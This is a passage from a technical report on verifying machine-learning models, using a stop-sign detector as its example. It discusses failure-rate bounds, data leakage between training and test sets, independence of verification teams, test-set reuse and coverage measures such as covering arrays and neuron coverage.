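A log of use gives some evidence about each condition's share of cases. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives a range for this share instead of a single value. If m of the M cases in a log belong to a condition, its expected share lies between m/(s + M) and (m + s)/(s + M), where s is the weight the assessor's prior opinion could carry. With s = 2, a log with 10 foggy cases in 1,000 gives 1.0% to 1.2%. This range covers only the effect of different prior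 opinions. Sampling error is larger here, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, so a team shouldn't rely on the formula alone.

The same researchers tested how much the profile matters in a system that reads hazard statements for chemicals. They had assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with a single hazard statement. When they let this share vary from 5% to 35%, the range of possible failure rates widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. In this example, the limited test results caused more uncertainty than the profile did. The tests covered only nine substances, chosen for convenience, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. The comparison is still worth copying, because a team can use it to decide whether to do more testing or to study how people use the system.

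*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) presents a stricter method for models that pass every test. The paper considers systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers test such a system on several classes of incident, but the mix in operation may differ from the mix in the tests.

Suppose the system passes all n_c tests in every class c. If its true failure rates are m_c, the probability of this result is the product of the terms (1 − m_c)^(n_c). The method considers every set of failure rates for which this probability is at least α, which is 5% for a claim with 95% confidence, and looks for the one that gives the highest failure rate in use. Since (1 − m)^n is at most e^(−mn), all these sets satisfy Σ n_c m_c ≤ ln(1/α). In the worst case, all the failures fall in the class with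 the most use per test. The failure rate in use is therefore at most

max(u_c / n_c) × ln(1/α),

where the maximum is over the classes. When the tests match the profile, this reduces to ln(1/α)/N for N tests in total, or about 3/N at 95% confidence.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes, where the rarest class has 6 tests and makes up 0.2% of expected use. The bound is 0.001 if that expectation is right. If the rarest class actually makes up 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 0.040, because only six tests cover a tenth of the real demands. Adding 300 tests to that class would limit the worst case to about 0.0023 if any one class were up to ten percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep the bound at 0.001.

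This is a strong argument for over-representing rare conditions even when the aim is to measure reliability. Suppose a detector passes 299 independent tests in each of 16 conditions. Its failure rate is then below 1%, with 95% confidence, for any mixture of those conditions, so the team doesn't need a profile. When the profile is known, however, an unbalanced set supports a weaker claim about use than a random set of the same size. If the half-hard set of 10,000 cases produced no failures, it would support the same claim as roughly 5,050 random cases.

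The bound applies only if the model never fails in the tests, which is realistic for a reactor's shutdown system but rarely for a detector in dense fog. It also assumes that the tests in each class are a fair sample of that class and that the testers can always recognise a failure. If the model sometimes fails, the team must instead use upper limits for each condition and a range of profiles.

### Where to set the pass mark

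The simplest pass mark sets the same limit for every condition, as in the requirement that the stop-sign detector reach 0.90 throughout its operating domain. If the failure rate is below 1% in each condition, it is below 1% in any mixture of them. The limit also protects people who often encounter a condition that is rare overall, such as drivers in a foggy valley.

Requiring a model to pass a separate test in each of many conditions makes a good model more likely to fail, but it does not make a bad model more likely to pass. If the model breaks the limit in one condition and each test has 95% confidence, the chance that it passes them all is at most 5%. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.1% in each of 16 conditions is ten times better than a limit of 1%. In one condition, it has a 74% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure, but its chance of doing so in all 16 is less than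 1%. A team that wants such a detector to pass needs more cases in each condition and a rule, fixed in advance, that allows some failures.

A single limit can also be impossible for any camera to meet in fog so thick that the sign is barely visible, while a limit loose enough for that fog would allow far too many misses in clear air. Engineers could avoid this by setting separate limits for easy and hard cases, chosen so that the weighted total stays within what the whole system can tolerate. For instance, if hard cases make up 1% of use, limits of 0.15% for easy cases and 15% for hard ones would give just under 0.3% overall.

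This arithmetic gives rare conditions very loose limits. If the hard cases are pedestrians in wheelchairs, a limit of 15% would let a car fail to detect them 100 times as often as other people, and a good average would not make that acceptable. The limit for each condition should depend on how common the condition is, how much harm a failure would do, and what else could prevent that harm. A looser limit in fog may be reasonable if the car slows down and has more time to see each sign. Engineers also need to set the limits before they see the results, or they may choose limits that the model happens to meet.

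A limit based on human performance adjusts to the difficulty of the conditions, since people also see badly in fog. The human and the system have to be compared under the same conditions. Feng and colleagues cite a crash rate of about 1.9 per million miles for average drivers in the United States. The simulated car's rate on the two-lane highway works out to about 0.6 per million miles. This doesn't show that the car is safer than a human driver, because the human figure covers all kinds of roads and weather, while the car drove on one simple road in a simulation without weather.

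Crash statistics also reflect everything a driver does, so the team can't use them directly to set a limit for a component that recognises signs. To get a human baseline for that component, the team could test people on the same images under the same time pressure. It would still have to decide which people to test, because the average performance of a group that includes tired and drunk drivers is easier to match than that of a careful and competent driver. A human baseline is probably more useful for checking limits derived from the hazards than for replacing them.

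### What a failure in a hard condition shows

If a requirement covers every condition, a detector that misses too many signs in a fair sample of dense fog fails it, however rare dense fog is. The number of failures to expect on the road also depends on how common such fog is, which the test result doesn't show.

The size of the group limits how firm the conclusion can be. Three misses in 20 foggy images give a failure rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The detector may well meet a limit of 5%, so the team should collect more foggy images before rejecting it. These should be a random sample of foggy images, not ones chosen because an earlier detector missed them.

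A car may still be safe if a component fails its test, because it may have another way of detecting the junction. The safety engineers can use this backup to justify a different requirement, but they need evidence that it also works in dense fog. Fog doesn't affect a map, but a second camera would probably fail on the same signs.

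## How is verification data kept independent of development?

The verification team hides its cases from the developers, draws them from places and people that the development data does not include, and limits what the developers learn from each test. Suppose the team doesn't hide its cases. A stop-sign detector misses the signs in 8 of 20 foggy images, and the team sends those eight images to the developers, who add them to the training data. The next version finds all 20 signs, but it may still miss 40% of the signs in other foggy images, because training can fit those eight images without changing how the model handles fog in general.

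Hawkins and colleagues argue for keeping verification data secret from developers because they expect developers who can see it to adopt techniques that get round specific samples. This can happen without any cheating. A developer who has seen one picture of a sign behind a branch will naturally test each new version of the model on it. The picture then no longer represents other half-hidden signs, so success on it is weak evidence that the model can handle them.

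### How test data reaches development

Information about test data can reach developers even if nobody sends them the data. The simplest form of this data leakage is the same file appearing in both the training and test sets. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) found that the training and test sets in one version of a popular collection of retinal scans overlapped by 92%. Language models have the same problem when their training text includes published test questions.

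Exact copies are easy to find by comparing files byte by byte. *ReuScope* (2026) did this for the 4,385 test images of a medical imaging competition. None matched the public training images, but one matched a public validation image that had a different label, and the test set itself contained eight groups of duplicates. A byte comparison can't find a copy that someone has cropped or saved again, or a second photograph of the same scene.

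Near-copies are harder to avoid because cameras and scanners produce them in large numbers. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. With such a split, if a car takes 30 frames of each sign it passes, nearly every validation frame has a near-copy in the training data. Another engineer had found recordings that showed the same scene from opposite directions, with quite different pixels.

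Preparing the data can also cause leakage. Developers often rescale images using the average brightness of the whole collection, so the test images slightly affect the training. Tampu and colleagues say that developers should calculate such statistics from the training set alone. They also warn against making altered versions of images, such as rotated ones, before splitting the collection, since versions of one image can then end up in both the training and test sets. Filling in missing values is riskier, because if a program uses the known outcome to guess a missing value, the guess can add information about the answer to the test data.

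Developers can leak information just by choosing the model with the best test result. If 20 candidates are each right 90% of the time, make independent errors and are tested on the same 1,000 cases, the best will score about 91.8% on average, although it is no better than the others. Repeatedly re-splitting the data has a similar effect. One engineer told Babu and colleagues that this leaves no valid test set, because images move between training and testing.

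Developers can also learn about verification findings through informal conversation. If a tester mentions over lunch that the detector performs poorly on half-hidden signs at dusk, the developers may work on exactly that. The verification team might have chosen to share the same finding in a formal report, but then it would have a record of what the developers knew before the next test.

### How much leakage can inflate a score

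Researchers often cut three-dimensional MRI scans of the brain into flat slices and train a network on those. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of a common mistake, letting slices from one person appear in both the training and test sets. They trained three networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They split the data either by person, so that all of a person's slices were in the same set, or by slice, so that a person's slices could be in both. The table gives the accuracy on the test slices, averaged over the three networks.

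| Data | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 200 | 67% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's disease, small samples | 34 | 55% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease | 200 | 48% | 95% |
| Random diagnoses | 200 | 51% | 95% |

In the last row, the researchers gave each person a random diagnosis, so there was nothing about the disease to learn. The networks still reached 95% accuracy when the data was split by slice, presumably by recognising each person's brain and recalling its label. The networks for Parkinson's disease did no better than guessing on new people, yet splitting by slice made them look almost accurate enough for clinical use. With fewer people in the data, true accuracy fell and the inflated score rose slightly, so the overestimate was larger for smaller datasets.

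The faulty test used different slices from those used in training, so it satisfied the wording of the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, which requires test data to be disjoint from the learning data. A team therefore has to decide whether images, patients, streets or hospitals must be disjoint. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks heavily overfitted the training data, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

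In similar experiments on scans of the eye and breast, Tampu and colleagues found that faulty splits raised accuracy by 5 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 60% to 90% on one collection of retinal scans, but only from 93.5% to 97.8% on the breast scans. Tampu and colleagues suggest that the breast task was easier, so training on tissue that also appeared in the test set helped less.

Verification data may not be independent of development data if both were recorded on the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines models that map the road around a car from its cameras and other sensors. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. A model could therefore score well by recognising the place and recalling its map. Separating the sets by location lowered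 the mean average precision of some methods by more than 45 points out of 100. It also changed some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best.

The nuScenes data was split by time, mainly for work on detecting moving objects such as cars. That is reasonable for cars, since a different one will probably be there on the next visit, but a stop sign will still be in the same place. The right split therefore depends on what the model has to do and where it will be used. For a shuttle that only ever drives one route, knowing the route is a legitimate advantage, though the team would still need to test what happens when someone puts up a new sign.

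### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. They counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. They have continued the list on a Princeton University web page of the same name, which by May 2024 covered 648 papers in 30 fields.

In one of those fields, the prediction of civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan checked papers that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All the claims depended on leakage. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. After the leakage was corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

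The total of 648 is not an estimate of how often leakage occurs, because the reviews differ in size and method. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the papers. The count also depends on the criteria for including a paper. The 2022 table listed all 62 papers from a review of radiology research, but the current table lists 16 of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly than this report does, to include test data that does not come from the distribution the claim is about. By that definition, using a verification set full of foggy scenes would count as leakage if a team took the raw failure rate on that set as the failure rate on the road, but not if the team used it to make a claim about performance in fog.

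Poor reporting makes leakage hard to rule out. In the systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, about 31% of the studies represented brain images as slices or patches. Few of the studies that trained networks on these slices or patches reported splitting the data by person, though some may have done so without mentioning it.

A separate verification team prevents some of these mistakes, but it has to know what to look for. Babu and colleagues interviewed ten people at one company. All the engineers who built models or handled their data had encountered leakage. The design and verification engineers had no examples from their own work and were more concerned with whether the data covered enough scenarios. The sample is small and includes only two verification engineers, but it suggests that a company could make people responsible for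 preventing leakage when they have no experience of finding it.

### Finding and preventing leaks

The engineers' first warning sign was a result that seemed too good, such as high performance in a scenario with little training data. This sign can reveal a large leak, but it is less useful when developers already expect a model to score 99%.

Comparing the data directly is more reliable. Some of the engineers use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, then look for pairs of images with similar lists. They also use GPS positions to group recordings from the same area. A team can then keep each group entirely on one side of the split, and check each new batch of images before adding it. One engineer recommended a fixed evaluation set from completely different locations.

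Leakage between development and verification data has to be defined by shared scenes rather than shared conditions such as weather. One engineer counted images with the same weather as leakage. If a team followed that rule strictly, it could never test a detector in fog after training it in fog, and the test would measure how the detector performs in weather missing from its training data. For most purposes, fog images from a different road on a different day are independent enough.

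The experiment with random diagnoses suggests another check. The team gives each person a random label, then trains and tests a model. All slices from one person must have the same label, so that recognising the person helps the model predict it. Accuracy well above chance then indicates leakage, because the model can only have recognised the person. When Tampu and colleagues tried random labels, they found a fairly weak signal of leakage (p = 0.071) for the collection with the 92% overlap and none for the others. Some of their other splits were also faulty, so this check can miss leakage.

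### How much separation a model needs

Hawkins and colleagues say that the more critical the model is, the more independent its verification data should be. The data can come from different sources, such as different hospitals. The engineers can simply be different people, or they can come from a separate team or organisation. The table lists these options.

| What is separate | What this helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
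|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Near-copies, and shortcuts tied to one scanner or place | Developers can look at the cases and tune the model to them |
| Person | Developers choosing cases that suit their own model | Shared folders and daily conversation |
| Team | Casual access to the cases | Pressure from a manager with a release date to meet |
| Organisation | Most internal pressure to pass the model | Limited knowledge of the system, and a wish to keep the client |

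The source of the data is separate from who does the testing. An outside laboratory is independent of the developers, but if it tests on slices from the same patients they used, information leaks between the development and verification data. A developer and a tester at neighbouring desks might use data from different hospitals without keeping the verification data secret from the developer.

AMLAS does not specify which degree of separation goes with which degree of risk, so the team has to justify its choice. For a model that sorts holiday photographs of road signs, it would be enough to take the verification data from a different source and keep it in a locked folder. For a detector that determines whether a car stops at a junction, a separate team seems like the minimum, and an outside organisation would be easier to justify if the car has no other way of detecting the junction.

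The safety case has to include evidence that the verification data was kept separate from development. In the argument pattern from Paterson and colleagues, claim G5.2 is that the verification of the model is independent of its development. Hawkins and colleagues require a verification log that records how the verification team kept its data from the developers. A useful log would list everyone who had access to the data, the rule for splitting it, the results of the similarity checks, and everything the developers were told after each test.

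Developers can still pass information to the testers when the two teams are separate. They often know where their model is weak, so the testers can look for realistic cases where it is likely to struggle. An outside organisation doing the testing particularly needs this help, along with the description of the operating domain and the hazard analysis.

### Blind spots that both teams share

Two teams can keep all their data apart and still make the same mistake. Suppose each team overlooks 10% of the hazards. If their oversights are independent, the two teams miss only 1% in common. If both use only a checklist that leaves out 8% of the hazards, they miss at least 8% in common.

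The table of features in the stop-sign requirements may be an example, because it has rows for rain and fog but none for snow. Two teams working from it could both leave out snow-covered signs, unless they happen to include some as obscured signs. Secrecy between the teams can't prevent this, because the gap is in a document that both are supposed to use.

Labelling rules can have the same effect. Suppose a company's handbook wrongly requires all labellers to outline only the visible part of a half-hidden sign. The detector learns to do this, and it scores very well because the verification labels contain the same error. But if the car estimates distance from the width of the box, it will place a sign whose left half is behind a van at twice its true distance.

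A shared simulator may be the most serious case, because teams rely on simulation for events that are too dangerous to record. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model trained on both real and simulated images. Hazards are more common in the simulated images, which also contain artefacts of the simulator, so the model could learn to treat the artefacts as a sign of danger. If the verification team uses the same simulator, its hazardous scenes contain the same artefacts and the model passes. Images of real hazards don't contain these artefacts, so the model could miss the hazards.

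The development and verification teams can guard against shared errors by using different tools and methods where such errors would matter most. Hawkins and colleagues recommend drawing data from diverse sources to avoid systematic errors. Their example is an earthquake detector with several sensors in different places, which lets engineers notice when one sensor drifts. They also suggest that a simulator may need its own assurance process.

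The verification team can write its own labelling instructions from the safety requirement without consulting the handbook. Both teams then label the same 200 spare images, and someone investigates each disagreement. This would immediately reveal the problem with half-hidden signs, provided the verification team reads the requirement correctly. The spare images should not come from the verification set, since the developers' labellers will see them.

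Differences of this kind are expensive, and they can't extend to everything, since both teams have to use images like those from the car's own camera for the data to be relevant. If that camera has a fault that appears only below freezing, both teams will miss it unless somebody records in winter. Road trials of the complete car are better for finding such a fault than another test on stored images.

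### Testing again after a failure

When a model fails verification, the developers change it and submit a new version, which creates a problem even if nothing leaks. Suppose that they submit ten candidates, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1%, and that the team tests each on 299 fresh cases. The limit is 1%, so none of them should pass. Each one has a 5% chance of getting through without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is

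1 − (1 − 0.99^299)^10 ≈ 40%.

Repeated attempts help much less when a candidate is clearly too dangerous. If its true failure rate is 2%, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 2.4%.

The team can correct for this by making each test stricter. If it allows ten attempts and wants a total risk of at most 5%, each test can have a risk of 0.5%, which takes 528 cases without a failure. If it doesn't know how many attempts there will be, it can allow a risk of 2.5% for the first and halve it each time. The first test then takes 368 cases, and each later one takes about 69 more than the one before. Either way, the team should report every attempt in the safety case, since a pass after nine failures is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

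Using each set only once is safest, but ten tests of 528 cases require 5,280 separate encounters with dense fog. A team can make this more manageable by collecting a large pool and drawing an unused part of it for each test, which keeps the labels and conditions consistent. It can replenish the pool with new recordings, which also capture changes such as new sign designs. If the team shows a case to the developers, it should remove all other images of the same sign from the pool.

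The developers still need to know what went wrong, so the team can describe the class of failure while keeping the samples secret. For instance, it might report that the detector misses 40% of signs in dense fog and does worst when a branch hides part of the sign. The developers then collect their own foggy images. This fits AMLAS, in which Paterson and colleagues expect the team to respond to a failed test by analysing the conditions in which the model fails, changing the robustness requirements if necessary and then gathering more data. A fresh test shows whether the developers have fixed the whole class of failure.

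### Reusing a test set

When new cases are too scarce for a fresh test set each time, the team may have to reuse the old one. This is risky because developers can fit a model to a test set using only the scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 images with two possible answers, and the developers submit 500 models that guess at random. Each will score slightly above or below 50%. If the developers reverse the answers of those below 50% and let all 500 models vote, the vote will score about 71% on this test on average, but 50% on any other. Developers can do the same thing more slowly, without intending to, by keeping each small change that raises the score.

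Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied how to prevent this. One of their arguments concerns the amount of information that a test gives away. Suppose that the developers' knowledge of the test set amounts to k bits, so that they could have received any of 2^k different messages. If a given bad model has a probability β of passing, a bad model chosen in the light of the message passes with probability at most

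2^k × β.

In the fog test, β is 0.99^n for a model at the 1% limit, so the team can offset each extra bit by adding about 69 cases (ln 2 / −ln 0.99).

This makes it possible to compare different kinds of feedback. If the developers hear only that a candidate failed, they won't know what to fix, but they also get the same message every time, which gives them nothing to fit a model to. The team can then use one set of 528 cases for all ten attempts, instead of 5,280 cases across ten fresh sets, as long as testing stops at the first pass and no information leaks another way.

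If the team names the worst of 16 conditions, there are 16 possible messages, or four bits, and reusing the set once takes 276 more cases in each condition. That is almost as many as the 299 in a fresh set. Reporting a pass or fail for all 16 conditions takes about 1,100 more in each. The formula covers the worst case, and real developers would probably exploit the feedback much less efficiently. Even so, a reused set seems best suited to reporting a single overall pass or fail, and a team that wants to give more detailed feedback should plan to use new data.

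Dwork and colleagues also developed two algorithms that answer an analyst's questions about the held-out data without giving the analyst direct access to it. One of them, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy is above a certain level. It works well if most answers are the expected ones, because these reveal little about the data.

The other algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets a value with random noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's record. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, n, as long as the number of times it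 detects overfitting grows no faster than n².

Thresholdout in its original form is poorly suited to verification data because it is designed for training and held-out data from the same distribution, where a gap in performance between the two indicates overfitting. A verification set full of hard cases should produce a gap even if the model has not overfitted, and Thresholdout can answer only a limited number of queries that reveal a gap. The team could compare the verification results with internal test data from the same conditions, rather than with training data, but only if the developers had enough of it.

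Strict limits also require many cases to keep the noise small enough. In the standard method for protecting an average over n cases, the noise has a typical size of 1/(εn), where a smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.1 and 299 cases, the noise is about 3.3 percentage points, more than three times a limit of 1%. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 10,000 cases. A team with 10,000 foggy images could simply divide them into 18 sets of 528 and use each set once.

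Reusing test data is more tempting in medicine, where new test cases require new patients and a manufacturer may want to update an approved model often. The US Food and Drug Administration helped fund *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), which is about testing successive changes to a model on the same data. The paper cites work by Gossmann, Pezeshk, Wang and Sahiner (2021) on reusing test data to measure the AUC of classifiers that keep changing.

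### Does secrecy delay repairs?

A developer might object that keeping test images secret puts people at risk, because when testers find that a model overlooks certain pedestrians, the engineers who could fix it can't see the images. A written description of the failure may also leave out the detail that reveals its cause. The developers know how their software crops and resizes each image, so they might recognise a cause in the images that the testers would miss.

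For a model that is already in use, this objection seems right. The team should hand over all the failing cases immediately, restrict where the system operates and pay for a new verification set. Keeping the cases secret would protect the value of the next test, but removing a known danger matters more. The AMLAS argument for hiding the data does not require the team to keep using the old set once it has a replacement.

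Before release, the objection is weaker, because a delay costs money but does not expose anyone to the model. Developers can also study the model's failures on the internal test data, because they can look at every image in it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers examine the images that a model got wrong, find that many were taken in bright sunlight, and collect more images like them. If the internal test data includes plenty of hard cases, developers will find many problems this way before verification starts.

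When testers can't describe a pattern in the failures, they can show the developers half of the failing cases and withhold the rest, with no scene appearing in both halves. Suppose the developers see 20 of 40 failures, and the next version handles 19 of those correctly. If it also handles 18 of the hidden cases, the repair probably covers the whole class of failure. If it handles only 4 of them, the developers have mostly fixed individual images. This comparison takes little extra work, but it can't replace the next verification test. The old version got all 40 cases wrong, so they can't show whether the repair has caused new failures elsewhere.

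## How can one measure what the set leaves out?

A team can list the conditions that matter and count how many of them, and of their combinations, appear in its data. The list will have gaps, so the team also needs a random sample of real use to estimate how often the system will meet a condition that isn't listed. Researchers have also tried to find gaps by recording which parts of a neural network the test data activates, but the results have been disappointing.

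### Why nobody can fill the whole table

At 299 images each, the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign requirement would take more than half a million images. Every new feature multiplies the total. If the engineers notice that the table has no row for snow and add one with four levels, the number of combinations rises to 6,912. The 16,856 combinations for the road-sign classifier that Hawkins and colleagues describe would take about five million images.

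The count also depends on how engineers divide continuous features into levels, such as the four chosen for fog. Ten levels for each of the six features would give a million combinations. Fewer levels make the table easier to fill but can hide a gap inside a level. Suppose "medium fog" means visibility of 100 to 300 metres, and all the medium-fog images have visibility close to 300. The table would show no gap, even though the detector might start to fail at 150 metres.

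Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for an argument supporting the chosen levels. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) explain in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that testers of conventional software divide a continuous variable into classes and assume that if the program works for one value in a class, it works for the others. A programmer can often check this assumption by looking in the code for the value at which the program's behavior changes. A neural network has no line of code that states this value, so the team has to find it by testing at finer steps.

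Comparing ranges avoids the need for levels. Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, have engineers specify the range of each feature that the data should cover. Their overlap index is the length covered by only one of the two ranges, expected or actual, divided by the length covered by at least one. It is 0 if the ranges are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the team expects visibility from 50 to 500 metres and its images run from 100 to 400, the index is 150/450 ≈ 0.33. On a collection of hand-drawn circles and squares, the index was between 0.4 and 1 for every feature, because nearly all the shapes were large, bright and in the centre. But the index is calculated for one feature at a time, so a set could cover the full ranges of fog and light without containing any foggy images taken at night.

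A complete list of missing combinations would be too long to read. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) proposes searching for missing patterns, which can leave some features unspecified. If no image shows a severely damaged sign in heavy fog, 144 of the 1,728 combinations are missing, but the team can report them all as one pattern.

### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing sets a more modest target, which is to include every combination of any two features, or any three, instead of all six. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the *t*-way combinatorial coverage of a data set as

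(number of *t*-way combinations in the data) / (number of valid *t*-way combinations).

For t = 2, a combination is a pair of levels from different features, such as heavy fog and darkness. The stop-sign table contains 183 such pairs and 847 triples. Each image contains 15 of the pairs and 20 of the triples, so a few well-chosen images can cover many of them.

A set that contains every *t*-way combination is called a covering array. For example, three features that are each either present or absent have eight combinations, but four images are enough to cover every pair.

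| Image | Fog | Dark | Half-hidden sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no". But no image shows a half-hidden sign in fog and darkness, which Paterson and colleagues give as an example of a hard case. The four combinations missing from the table also cover every pair, and they include this one. A team should therefore put in the cases that its experts consider hard, then let a program complete the array, for example by repeatedly adding the image that contains the most uncovered pairs.

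For the full stop-sign table, covering every pair takes at least 16 images, since two features with four levels each have 16 pairs. Covering every triple takes only 64. If the team collects 299 images for each of those 64 combinations, it has every triple at least 299 times in 19,136 images, whereas collecting 299 images for every combination in the full table would take 516,672. Using many different arrays would be better than repeating one, because with a single array all the images of a given triple might share the same levels of the other three features, and the team couldn't tell which feature caused a failure.

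Teams can also use combinations to compare two sets of data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage, the share of combinations in one set that are absent from another. If a log of real driving contains 150 of the 183 pairs and the verification data lacks 12 of those 150, the measure is 12/150, or 8%. It makes sense to collect data for those 12 pairs first, because they are known to occur on the road.

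### Do only a few features interact?

The case for covering arrays comes from studies of software failures. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes. Two conditions trigger this failure, so a test set with every pair of settings would reveal it. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

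The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive", though it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence may be somewhat biased towards simple failures. Only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough information to count the conditions, and a failure that needs many conditions is probably harder to describe.

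Learned models also fail less consistently than ordinary programs. The faulty oven fails whenever someone chooses those two settings, so one test of that pair reveals the fault. A detector that misses 40% of half-hidden signs in fog has a 60% chance of passing a test with one such image. Even if a covering array includes the right combination, the team needs many images of it.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing tests for models that answer questions about images. They distorted the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations of a distorted image with a distorted question. They then looked only at questions that a model answered correctly without distortion and under each of the 40 single distortions. Two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open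 model, answered 29% and 26% of these questions wrongly under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. Testing each distortion separately had missed these failures.

The table shows the share of these vulnerable questions that each method found with 25 tests per question.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
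| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest distortions. The failures seem real, since about 90% of them recurred when Wan and Wang repeated the tests. The models were fairly small and the questions had nothing to do with safety, so the percentages may not carry over to a stop-sign detector.

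The experiment also shows that the number of interacting features depends on how testers define a feature. In these arrays, the kind of distortion and its strength were separate features, so a failure caused by slight blur and moderately garbled letters could depend on four features. If "slight blur" is instead one of 20 levels of a single image feature, and text distortions are combined in the same way, the same failure depends on two features, but covering every pair takes all 400 tests. A claim that a set covers all pairs therefore means little unless the team states which features it used.

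Results for pairs can still help predict results for larger combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that accuracies multiply if distortions act independently. A model that is right 90% of the time with one distortion, 80% with another and 70% with a third should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50% of the time with all three. Distortions often interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a second model on the results for one and two distortions and used it to predict the results for three and four. On five image and language tasks, the error in overall accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model under test. The predictions could help a team decide which combinations to test next, but they are too imprecise to replace the tests when the permissible miss rate is 5%. A small average error can also hide a large error for a particular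 combination.

### Coverage inside the network

Unlike these methods, neuron coverage doesn't need anyone to name the features, because it measures what happens inside the network. Testers pick a threshold and count the neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test input. If 850 of 1,000 neurons do, the coverage is 85%. The idea comes from code coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, and was introduced in 2017 by a system called DeepXplore. Hawkins and colleagues list neuron coverage as a possible form of verification evidence but note that the analogy with software isn't strict.

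The analogy with code coverage fails because a line of code that no test executes is certainly untested, while a neuron that has been active once may behave quite differently in combination with others. High coverage can also be easy to reach. If each neuron is active on a random 5% of images, 100 images will activate about 99.4% of the neurons, even if all 100 show clean signs on sunny days.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed another measure, surprise adequacy, in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (2019). It measures how far the network's internal response to an input is from its responses to the training data. In one version, testers find the nearest training image of the class that the model predicts, then divide the distance to it by the distance from that image to the nearest one of another class. They split the range of possible values into intervals and count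 how many contain at least one test input. The count can reveal that a test set contains only familiar images. However, an image of random speckle can also have a high surprise value, so filling every interval doesn't show that the set covers the operating domain.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes CIT4DNN, a method that applies covering arrays to features learned by a neural network. The network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers. CIT4DNN divides the space of these lists into regions and covers combinations of those regions. Nobody has to name the features, but the autoencoder learns them from existing images, so it is unlikely to have a region for something that nobody photographed.

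A coverage measure is useful for safety only if sets that score higher also reveal more failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the model's answers were concentrated on fewer classes.

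More recent results for language models are only slightly better. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined several coverage measures on five models built on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The coverage added by inputs that caused errors differed by only 0.32% from the coverage added by inputs that merely contained noise, which suggests that the measures respond to new inputs whether or not the model gets them wrong. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more inputs that fooled the model. The paper gives this increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

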